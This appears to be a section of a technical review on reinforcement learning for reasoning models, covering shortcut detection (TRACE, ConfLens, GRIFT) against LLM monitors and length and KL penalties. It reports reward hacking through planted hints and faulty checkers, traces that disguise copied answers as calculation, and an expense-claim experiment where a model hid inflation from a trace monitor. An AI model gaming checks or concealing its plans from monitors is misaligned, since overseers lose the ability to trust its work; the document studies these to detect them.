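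Filtering can cause the opposite error. Developers who discard groups of completions with equal rewards remove the easy problems as the model masters them. If they compute averages after filtering, average length may rise and accuracy may fall while the model improves. Averaging correct and wrong completions separately doesn't fully solve this, because the correct completions include more long solutions once the model begins to solve hard problems.

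Truncation affects the logged mean length of finished completions differently from that of all completions. For example, four completions of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,500 tokens average 2,375. If the longest grows to 5,000 tokens under a limit of 4,096, the mean of the finished completions falls to 2,000, even though the model is writing more. The mean of all four rises to 2,524, which is still below the 2,750 they would average without the limit. Lowering the limit during a run shortens completions immediately, before the model itself has changed.

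A new parser can change accuracy just as suddenly, as the parser audit described earlier showed. After changing the parser, the developer should rescore saved responses from earlier checkpoints before comparing them with new ones.

Even an undistorted mean length can make it hard to notice a shortcut that has only begun to spread. If 15% of completions shrink from 600 tokens to 20 and the rest stay at 600, the mean falls only to 513, while the 10th percentile, the length below which the shortest tenth of completions lie, falls to 20. The logged minimum would also show that at least one completion is very short, but not how many are.

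A better procedure is to run every checkpoint on the same problems with the same length limit and parser, and to plot the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of completion length separately for correct and wrong completions. Wu and colleagues also recommend tracking length distributions by correctness. If the correct completions split into a very short group and a long one, the developer can read the short ones and test whether the model still answers correctly when those questions are changed.

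### Cutting the trace short

Some shortcuts do not change length. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model with access to a shortcut and another without it. Length and KL divergence changed similarly in both runs. Their test, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), measures how early in the reasoning trace the model can give a rewarded answer.

The test cuts off a finished trace at several percentages of its length. At each cut, it adds the tags that close the reasoning and open the answer, so the model has to answer immediately. For a mathematics problem, the model answers five times at each cut, and the average reward of those answers is one point on a curve. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.

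Two invented traces, each cut at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, illustrate the score. The average rewards at these points are 0.8, 1, 1 and 1 for the first trace and 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 for the second. Estimating the area as the mean of the four rewards gives scores of 0.95 and 0.40. Both traces end with a correct answer and may be equally long, but the model that wrote the first apparently had its answer before most of the reasoning.

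Wang, Joshi and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold and flag responses that score above it. This assumes that the starting model was not already taking the shortcut. If it was, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss cases.

They built their shortcuts deliberately, so that they could check the results:

- **Hint in a mathematics problem:** the correct answer stood in front of the question, where it looked like a problem number.
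- **Faulty check in mathematics:** the checking program accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- **Hint in a programming problem:** the prompt contained the solution, told the model not to use it, and asked it to admit cheating if it did.
- **Faulty check in programming:** the checking program accepted any code that contained the keyword "else".

To label responses in the hint settings, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model then failed, they counted its original success as a shortcut. For the faulty checks, they rescored the answer with a sound checking program.

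One response concerns the number of ways to arrange seven books on a shelf. The model writes that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48, the correct answer, which the prompt gave as a hint. The product is actually 96, so the model evidently took its answer from the hint, even though the trace looks like a calculation.

The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a second language model that reads the reasoning trace and judges whether it really solves the problem. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that were flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints in every problem, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor less than 0.1.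 When only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained hints, or half had a faulty check, TRACE still rose above 0.8 once the model had learned the shortcut.

The monitor's failures depended on the kind of shortcut. Under the faulty mathematics check, a model could reason normally and add a minus sign at the end, leaving little for a monitor to find. TRACE detected these responses because the model's answers were already negative when it was forced to answer early. The monitor did better when the hint required calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, because the model had to write the calculation out.

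TRACE can also help find an unknown shortcut. The researchers divided responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the disguised problem numbers. But the researchers had already told it in the prompt that shortcut cases typically had hints at the beginning, which made the task easier than finding a flaw with no clue.

The method cuts the reasoning trace, so it can't be used on a model that doesn't write one. In one programming experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison. A plot of completion length would have shown that the model had stopped reasoning.

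### Confidence that rises too early

TRACE needs a checking program to score the forced answers, and it must generate several answers at every cut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConfLens, a method that takes less computation. ConfLens measures how sure the model already is of some answer, right or wrong, rather than whether an early answer would earn reward.

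ConfLens divides a trace into steps. After each step, it adds the tags that would make the model answer, then reads the probabilities the model gives to the next token. The confidence at that step is the negative entropy of those probabilities:

$$C=\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If the model gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each, $C$ is −1.39. If it gives one token 0.99 and another 0.01, $C$ is −0.06. As in TRACE, the area under the curve gives a score for the whole trace, and a high score means that confidence came early.

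The calculation uses only the first token of the answer. A model may assign a high probability to a number starting with 1 while the remaining digits are still uncertain, and the first token is even less informative about a long answer. This may be one reason detection worked less well on code questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference more generally to answer length, saying that longer answers make the distribution over final answers harder to estimate.

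The tests covered three settings. In the explicit-hint setting, a model without special training was told that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number, and that number was correct. In the implicit-hint setting, the model was trained with GRPO on problems whose prompts contained the answer, disguised as a question number in mathematics and placed without explanation at the start of the prompt in code. In the reward-bias setting, the checking program also accepted any number divisible by 5 in mathematics and any answer containing the digit 2 in code.

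The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the monitor.

| Task and setting | Monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, reward bias | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
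| Code, reward bias | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens and TRACE detect shortcut reasoning almost equally well in mathematics when the model has learned the shortcut in training, and ConfLens does better on code. ConfLens is also faster, taking 0.35 seconds per mathematics problem compared with 3.82 for TRACE. However, TRACE scored higher on mathematics with a Llama model and implicit hints, at 0.937 compared with 0.890 for ConfLens.

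These scores probably overstate what a developer would achieve with an unknown shortcut. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds for TRACE and ConfLens that gave the best F1 on a labelled validation set, which a developer would not have. The monitor may also have been at a disadvantage, because its published prompt has a place for the response but not the question, so it may never have received the hint.

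The labels contain some noise. Zhang and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. If a model ignores the hint and solves a problem in half its attempts, a test that uses only one attempt without the hint would count half of the model's correct answers as shortcuts. Repeating the test several times for each problem would reduce the error.

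Asking the model how confident it is doesn't work as a substitute. In one version, the model judged whether its partial reasoning would lead to a correct answer. On math problems with explicit hints, its confidence ranked a shortcut response above an honest one in only 28.3% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The model often reported less confidence when taking a shortcut.

A model can also keep using shortcuts after the hints are removed. For example, a model trained with implicit hints received a problem about students in mathematics and language classes, with no hint and no answer options. It correctly calculated 39, then wrote that 28 would fit the options typical of such problems, and answered 28.

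### Shortcuts that have only begun

Existing detectors do worst before the shortcut becomes dominant in training, when detection is most useful. Zhang and colleagues found that both ConfLens and TRACE had more difficulty when a model had started to use hints but did not yet depend on them. Wang, Pham and colleagues reported the same for TRACE, which reached an F1 of at most 0.53 early in their mathematics run, compared with at most 0.43 for the monitor.

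Detectors score lower early in training partly because shortcuts are still rare. A detector that catches 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 10% of honest responses has an F1 of 0.90 when half of the responses are shortcuts. When only 5% are shortcuts, most of the responses it flags are honest and its F1 falls to 0.47, even though its error rates are the same. The shortcuts may also be harder to recognise at this stage. A model that has just begun to use a hint may still work through part of the problem, so its early answers may be less certain.

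Wang, Pham and colleagues propose GRIFT, a method that uses gradients to detect shortcut reasoning. For each response, GRIFT calculates how a small set of added parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. It compresses each result into a short vector and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A strong language model then inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the shortcuts.

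GRIFT detected shortcuts reliably from the first mathematics checkpoints tested, before the behaviour became dominant around step 20. On multiple-choice logic questions, it reached an F1 of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for the monitor. The labels for those questions came from GPT-5's judgement of the reasoning, not from a change in the prompt. GRIFT performed worse once more than 90% of responses used the shortcut, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size.

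### When an early answer is honest

A model can sometimes answer early without cheating because some questions need little reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activations partway through their reasoning. On MMLU, where many questions ask for recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before it appeared in the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the models seemed to need more of their reasoning. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

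A model in this position could get a high score from TRACE or ConfLens without using any hint. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE suits tasks that need written reasoning, and that a model may overthink easy problems after it has found the answer. They suggest comparing the trained model with the starting model on clean questions to see how much of the increase comes from overthinking. On multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess from the options, they found that models relied less on their traces after training. This makes early answers harder to interpret on the kind of task where shortcuts seem most likely.

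The finding about early answers may not hold for all models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applied a similar procedure to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering MMLU questions. A quarter of the way through the trace, its probe predicted the final letter in 29.4% of cases, hardly better than the 26.7% from always choosing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end. The probe read a window of 64 tokens instead of the whole trace so far, and one of the experiment's controls failed, so the result is weak evidence against Boppana and colleagues' finding.

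### Long traces that do no work

A long trace does not necessarily mean that the model is reasoning its way to the answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an online essay, argues that much of a trained model's trace may be left over from earlier in training. An outcome reward reinforces the whole text of a successful completion, including parts that had no influence on the answer. As training continues, the model may learn to compute the answer in the single pass that produces the answer token. The old text then remains because no training pressure removes it.

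The essay's main evidence is an experiment with loan applications. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct learned to approve or reject invented applicants described by attributes such as age, income and nationality. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. For the essay, the researcher Andy Arditi took a trained model that followed its rule in 99.5% of cases and made it answer without reasoning. It still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for an analysis.

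The essay attributes the remaining loss to unfamiliarity, since the model had always written an analysis during training. The analysis may also have contributed to the model's accuracy. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the trained model would have kept about 63% of its advantage over guessing in the better of the two tests. A fairer comparison would give the model some training without the analysis before measuring the loss.

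One reader of the essay expected a length penalty to remove most idle text. The essay's author agreed but warned that the penalty might also encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The same reader suspected that the essay's examples came from unfamiliar inputs or from training that did not reward outcomes alone. Another reader objected that many tasks, such as a 20-line proof, are too hard for a single internal pass. The author replied that a model might do five steps in one pass and still write out all 20, so part of a useful trace could be idle.

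A third reader described a related experiment in which a model filed expense claims. The model earned more reward for larger claims but lost reward if its trace showed a plan to lie. It learned to write an innocent-looking trace and then inflate the amounts, and it still inflated them when the reader deleted the trace. The same reader had tried but failed to produce a case in which the model needed its trace for planning and still hid the plan from the monitor. Traces the model does not use may therefore be a problem mainly on tasks simple enough to solve without them.

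Experiments on a wider range of tasks support that qualification. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. They measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed when they cut its trace at different points. A value near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the trace. The measure fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1.

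Another test is to train a separate model to answer the same tasks directly and compare its accuracy with that of the model trained to reason. In one study, training with reasoning gave accuracy about 5 points lower than training without it on tasks where the trace had little influence on the answer and another model could not recover the answer from the trace. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave accuracy 18 points higher. Training the separate model takes a lot of compute, but it directly tests whether written reasoning improves accuracy on a task.

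A very short trace is sometimes harmless. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to produce a final answer from several candidate solutions. The model's trace soon shrank to the placeholder text from the prompt, and a version trained without any trace was only slightly less accurate, probably because the candidate solutions already contained most of the reasoning.

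Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between the length of a trace and its influence on the answer in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But *Beyond Semantics* reports experiments in which trace length had little to do with how much computation a problem required, and in which GRPO raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. A developer therefore can't rule out shortcut reasoning just because a model's traces have stayed long.

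A reasoning trace can influence a model's answer and still be unsound. In experiments by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, training raised their measure of influence from 0.23 to 0.51 on hard competition problems and accuracy from 11% to 56%, and the traces became longer and more detailed. One problem asks for the area between the graphs of |x| and 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with the wrong corners and calculates half of 6 × 1.5, so its written steps lead to the correct answer but solve a different problem.

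## Limits on length and on drift from the starting model

Detecting a shortcut does not remove it, so developers also try to prevent shortcuts by restricting what the model can learn. A regulariser is a restriction that may lower reward during training but improves results on new data. Two common restrictions are limits on how much the model writes and on how far it drifts from the starting model. Neither is certain to be a regulariser. If a length limit halves the cost of each answer at the same accuracy, that is a useful gain in efficiency, but it is not evidence that the model handles new tasks better.

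### A fixed penalty or a threshold

The simplest restriction is a fixed penalty. If $R$ is the reward and $C$ is the quantity to limit, the developer chooses a weight $\lambda$ in advance and trains the model to maximize $R-\lambda C$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the model does badly at the task to keep $C$ low.

The developer can instead set a threshold for the cost and let the weight adjust itself. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined this approach with GRPO. With one constraint, the problem is

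$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $J_R$ and $J_C$ are its average reward and cost, and $d$ is the threshold. Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and each training step changes it in proportion to $J_C-d$. Suppose the cost is the share of wrong answers, the threshold is 10%, and 25% of answers are wrong. With a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.015 per step, so wrong answers become steadily more expensive. Once only 5% are wrong, $\lambda$ falls by 0.005 per step and the main reward counts for more again.

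GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort these weights. If the developer adds up the rewards and costs before standardising the total, each part's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. With equal weights, a part with a standard deviation of 0.4 has four times the influence of one with 0.1. Constrained GRPO standardises each part before adding them up, so the multipliers keep their intended proportions.

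Girgis and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models. The main reward was for short responses, and the constraints were correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer. The table shows accuracy, with average length in tokens in brackets. Like this method, GDPO standardises each part separately, but it has no self-adjusting multipliers. PPO-Lagrangian uses multipliers with PPO.

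| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| Constrained GRPO, rewards added first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

The difference is clearest in the 7B model, which cut its responses to 127 tokens under GDPO and was 11.9 points less accurate than under Constrained GRPO. The multiplier evidently kept the model from sacrificing accuracy to shorten its responses. But all these results are for GSM8K, so they do not measure transfer to new tasks.

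An experiment with a driving model comes somewhat closer to a test on new data. In simulated scenes that started from disturbed positions, the model scored 0.444 before reinforcement learning, 0.381 after GRPO on the driving score, and 0.516 after Constrained GRPO with limits on collisions and on leaving the road. The task was still driving, though. Plain GRPO also lowered the score on ordinary unseen scenes, from 0.651 to 0.612, so it may have optimised the score badly rather than overfitted to the training scenes.

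The same kind of multiplier can enforce other requirements, such as those Faithful GRPO places on the content of the reasoning.

### Drift from the starting model

The KL penalty penalizes drift from the starting model, which can preserve variety, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' small models, and can keep the model from adopting a rare shortcut. Suppose the starting model skips its reasoning in 1% of responses and training makes it skip every time. The divergence from that one change is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. If the penalty is applied to the reward for a whole response, it subtracts 0.46 with a coefficient of 0.1 and 1.4 with a coefficient of 0.3. With the coefficient of 0.001 used in *DeepSeek-R1*, it subtracts only 0.005, far too little to outweigh even a small gain in reward. That fits the audio experiment, in which a penalty of this size did not stop the reasoning from disappearing.

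The penalty also applies to useful changes, such as learning to check work, because they too move the model away from its starting point. DAPO and VAPO, two well-known training recipes, drop the penalty as an unnecessary limit on reward. Dropping it also avoids running a second copy of the model for comparison.

Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and logic. A strict format reward required a block of reasoning followed by an answer. A looser one accepted any alternation of reasoning and answers, or an answer alone. With the looser reward, every model ended up giving only answers.

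This usually lowered accuracy. The strict reward gave better results in 21 of 24 comparisons, and the average difference across all 24 was 3.6 points. For Qwen-2.5 7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 92.4% with the strict reward and 85.5% with the looser one. The models skipped reasoning that would have earned them more reward for correctness, but this broke no rule because the looser reward explicitly allowed direct answers.

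To see the effect of drift, Sanyal and colleagues compared KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 under the looser reward. With 0.1, the model moved far from its starting point, adopted the answer-only format and received a high reward, while with 0.3 it stayed closer and received less. In one run, the divergence jumped at around step 600, then reward rose and length fell steeply. They attribute the rise in reward to the format reward, not to more correct answers.

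The jump is weak evidence that drift caused the shortcut, because any sudden change in behaviour increases the divergence. The comparison between coefficients is better evidence, but both values are much larger than those in *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1*, and the researchers do not compare the two models on held-out tasks. A strong KL penalty can block a shortcut, but this experiment can't show whether the model then generalises better.

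Other experiments in the paper tested which rewards a model learns first. One gave equal rewards for three layouts: a boxed answer, a boxed answer with answer tags, and both of these with a block of reasoning. Models learned to box the answer first and learned the more demanding layouts later. When the fullest layout earned four times as much as the box alone, models still learned the box first, but then learned the other two layouts together. In a third version, the layouts earned equal rewards, but a response could earn the reward for only one of them, and every model settled on the simplest.

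Sanyal and colleagues attribute this result to a general tendency to learn whatever is easiest. It could also have a simpler explanation, since training reinforces only what the model already produces and equal rewards do not favor a harder layout.

### Why a small length penalty can take over

In GRPO with a plain outcome reward, a group in which every answer is wrong has no effect on the model. With a length penalty, such a group pushes the model towards shorter answers. Suppose a group has eight wrong answers of 1,000 tokens and eight of 3,000, and the penalty is 0.01 times the share of an 8,192-token limit that each answer uses. The rewards differ by only 0.0024, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the shorter answers get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3 would not change these advantages. The pressure towards brevity is as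 strong as the pressure towards correctness in a group where half the answers are right.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, argue that this effect causes the collapse of training runs with length penalties. In their account, a penalty on wrong answers steadily pushes the model towards shorter reasoning in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and occasionally pushes it much harder when every answer in a group is wrong. For a problem the model solves 20% of the time, 2.8% of groups of 16 answers contain only wrong ones.

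When the lengths in a group are similar, the problem is that a difference of a few tokens can count as much as a difference in correctness. The paper's claim that advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more alike is mistaken. In a group of two with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

To test the effect, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps. In every run in the table, correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and only the coefficient for wrong answers varied. They tested each model on MATH-500 every 200 steps.

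| Coefficient for wrong answers | Final accuracy | Final length, in tokens | First test below 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | – |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 | Never |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 | Step 800 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 | Step 600 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 | Step 800 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 | Step 1,000 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that even a tiny length penalty on wrong answers causes collapse. Across all their experiments, every method they classed as using such a penalty collapsed, compared with one in six of the others.

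The table casts doubt on this explanation. One of the two runs without a penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, and runs with larger coefficients collapsed later, not earlier. The published formula may explain the delay. It subtracts $\beta(1-\ell/L)$ from the reward of a wrong answer, where $\beta$ is the coefficient, $\ell$ the answer's length and $L$ the length limit. With $\beta$ at 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 3,000 tokens loses 0.063, so the formula penalises longer wrong answers less. If the training code followed the formula, the penalty on wrong answers worked against the collapse. The order of the collapses could also be due to chance, since there was only one run for each nonzero coefficient.

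The bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared, is a more likely cause. The same arithmetic applies to groups in which every answer is correct, and a good model produces these far more often. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain only correct answers. GRPO-LEAD, another method in the comparison, also collapsed, even though its published formula gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 and adjusts rewards for length only when the answer is correct.

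Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and compares their length with the running average for recent correct answers. The bonus's weight starts at 0.02, grows slowly while accuracy holds, and shrinks when accuracy drops by two points or more. The model's average response on MATH-500 fell to 2,134 tokens, with 88.4% accuracy. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, however, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

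Accuracy on three other mathematics benchmarks stayed the same or rose, but Lee and colleagues say the gains over training on correctness alone are not statistically significant. They present efficiency as the method's main benefit. Because ACOER changes several things at once, the results can't show which change prevented the collapse.

### Penalties that apply only to correct answers

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, provide more direct evidence that a penalty on correct answers is enough to cause collapse. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Wrong answers earned 0 whatever their length, and correct ones earned

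$$r=1-0.2\,s\!\left(\frac{\ell-\mu}{\sigma_\ell}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths in the group, and $s$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. By the end, responses were 90% shorter and average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 81.90% to 68.48%. Most of the loss was on hard mathematics: accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 74.1% to 32.1%.

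*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports tests of an earlier penalty of the same form on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 87.2% with plain GRPO, 76.0% with a penalty coefficient of only 0.01, and 60.5% with a coefficient of 0.2. Accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems did not fall. The arithmetic predicts this difference, because groups with only correct answers are common on easy problems and rare on hard ones.

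Dai and colleagues' solution, GRPO-λ, penalises length only in the 20% of groups in each batch with the most correct answers, and uses the plain outcome reward for the rest. Training remained stable for 100 steps, average accuracy rose to 83.42%, and responses were about 47% shorter. The penalty can dominate most easily in the groups selected for it, so the method probably works by limiting how often it dominates.

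*Step-GRPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts steps of reasoning instead of tokens. It treats words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as boundaries between steps. During training, the program pauses at each boundary, has the model attempt an answer, and ends the response there if the model is confident enough. A correct response gets a higher reward if it has fewer steps than the average correct response in its group. However, a model could lower its count by dropping the word "Wait" while keeping the text around it.

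The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks and, in brackets, response length as a share of the untrained model's. The ordinary length penalty comes from Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, and also lowers the reward for long wrong answers.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 79.3% | 61.2% |
| GRPO | 80.9% (90%) | 79.3% (87%) | 66.1% (88%) |
| GRPO with length penalty | 78.4% (53%) | 77.6% (53%) | 60.7% (58%) |
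| GRPO-λ | 79.9% (63%) | 77.5% (62%) | 61.9% (68%) |
| Step-GRPO | 82.1% (68%) | 79.1% (69%) | 63.2% (70%) |

The ordinary penalty did worse than plain GRPO at every size. Chen and colleagues also show that validation accuracy with this penalty fell from about 82% to 74% during training as responses shrank. Step-GRPO did better than the ordinary penalty but beat plain GRPO only on the largest model, by 1.2 points, of which 1.1 came from solving two more problems on AIME 2025. GRPO-λ didn't improve on the untrained 8B model here, unlike in Dai and colleagues' own tests.

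The clearest case of shorter responses with better scores is GR³, the method proposed in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. It multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length instead of subtracting a penalty:

$$\hat R=\frac{R}{1+0.33\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. A correct answer earns 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half that length, and 0.60 at twice that length. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model can't make up for a mistake by being brief. The researchers chose 0.33 as the strongest setting at which a correct answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. They also discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum, which removes the groups where length alone would decide the advantages.

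They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on mathematics and, separately, on programming. The table shows scores, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8 (6,385) | 90.3 (7,256) | 93.0 (3,090) |
| MATH-500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
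| LiveCodeBench | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| MultiPL-E (programming) | 69.7 (4,121) | 71.1 (4,794) | 70.9 (2,127) |

GR³ beat plain GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks and scored slightly lower on both programming benchmarks. The researchers suggest that long responses spread the learning signal over many unimportant tokens. Shorter responses are also less likely to reach the length limit before they are finished. The problems were new but of the same kind as in training, so restricting length improved performance within mathematics, but whether the improvement transfers to other subjects remains unknown.

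The length restriction in GR³ looks more like regularisation in a test on open-ended conversation, where the reward came from a trained model that tends to favour long answers. Plain GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised it to 44.1. The restriction corrected for the reward model's known bias towards long answers, but a simple check of the final answer does not have this bias.

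### How short is too short

A fixed length limit lowers accuracy more on some problems than on others. In the GR³ researchers' comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a 4,000-token limit scored 32.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0 for plain GRPO. On MATH-500, the limit lowered its score by less than a point.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several length-control methods on several models. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming. This partly reconciles the conflicting results, since a length penalty could help a model that writes too much and hurt one that already writes little.

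As reasoning length increased, the most common answer across many attempts kept becoming more accurate, even where the accuracy of single attempts levelled off or fell. The decline at greater lengths therefore does not mean that longer reasoning leads the model to the wrong conclusion. If 45% of attempts at a problem give the right answer and the rest scatter over many different wrong ones, a single attempt fails more often than not, but the most common answer is right. The best length depends on whether the user takes one answer or the most common of many.

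The spread of response lengths can also shrink while the average stays reasonable. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, studied training without answer labels, where the model's most common answer is treated as correct. The standard deviation of response length fell to between 400 and 650 tokens, but stayed between 800 and 1,500 when the model trained with true answers. The fall came before a decline in the share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts.

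Their remedy includes a bonus for unusual lengths. It applies only to problems on which the model's answers mostly agree, and only to responses that give the majority answer:

$$R_{\text{div}}=0.05\,\min\!\left(\frac{|\ell-\mu|}{\sigma_\ell+\epsilon},\,2\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of such responses, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a mean of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 500, responses of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens both earn 0.10, and one of 2,000 tokens earns nothing. The bonus therefore works against uniform length without favouring longer responses. It can't tell a different method from a padded copy of the same one, and Li and colleagues deliberately reward short responses that they themselves describe as shortcuts.

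Compared with the earlier label-free method, the full method raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 9.8 percentage points and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts by 18.7 points. But it also trains the model to check its own answers, so these gains cannot be attributed to the length bonus alone.

### Results outside mathematics

Most of these tests give new mathematics problems to models trained on mathematics. Chen and colleagues also tested their models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, so readers can compare several length limits on a subject outside the training data.

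| Training on mathematics | 8B | 4B | 1.7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 55.1% | 37.4% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | 54.6% | 51.0% | 39.4% | 48.3% |
| GRPO with an 8,192-token limit | 55.1% | 50.5% | 38.9% | 48.2% |
| GRPO with length penalty | 55.6% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 48.2% |
| GRPO with a penalty only near the limit | 62.6% | 50.0% | 36.9% | 49.8% |
| GRPO-λ | 60.1% | 48.0% | 34.3% | 47.5% |
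| Step-GRPO | 56.1% | 54.0% | 34.9% | 48.3% |

With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences between the trained models' averages are well within what chance could produce. Limiting length reduced the compute needed for responses but had no measurable effect on accuracy in science.

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, may also be a poor test of whether a model can still reason. When Dai and colleagues' model collapsed, its GPQA responses shrank from 8,741 tokens to 732, but its accuracy fell only from 55.6% to 53.8%. The same model lost more than half its accuracy on AIME 2024.

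Another group of researchers looked for changes in behaviour rather than in accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with the same form of penalty as Dai and colleagues, but did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. They saw no collapse, even with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6. This fits the idea that the division lets a small penalty dominate, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

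The trained model took more shortcuts on unrelated tasks. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained only one, it was right in 84% of attempts, compared with 94% before training, a difference of a little over two standard errors. In half of its failures, it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word. Asking it to work step by step brought back the more careful method. The researchers did not run this test on a model trained without the penalty.

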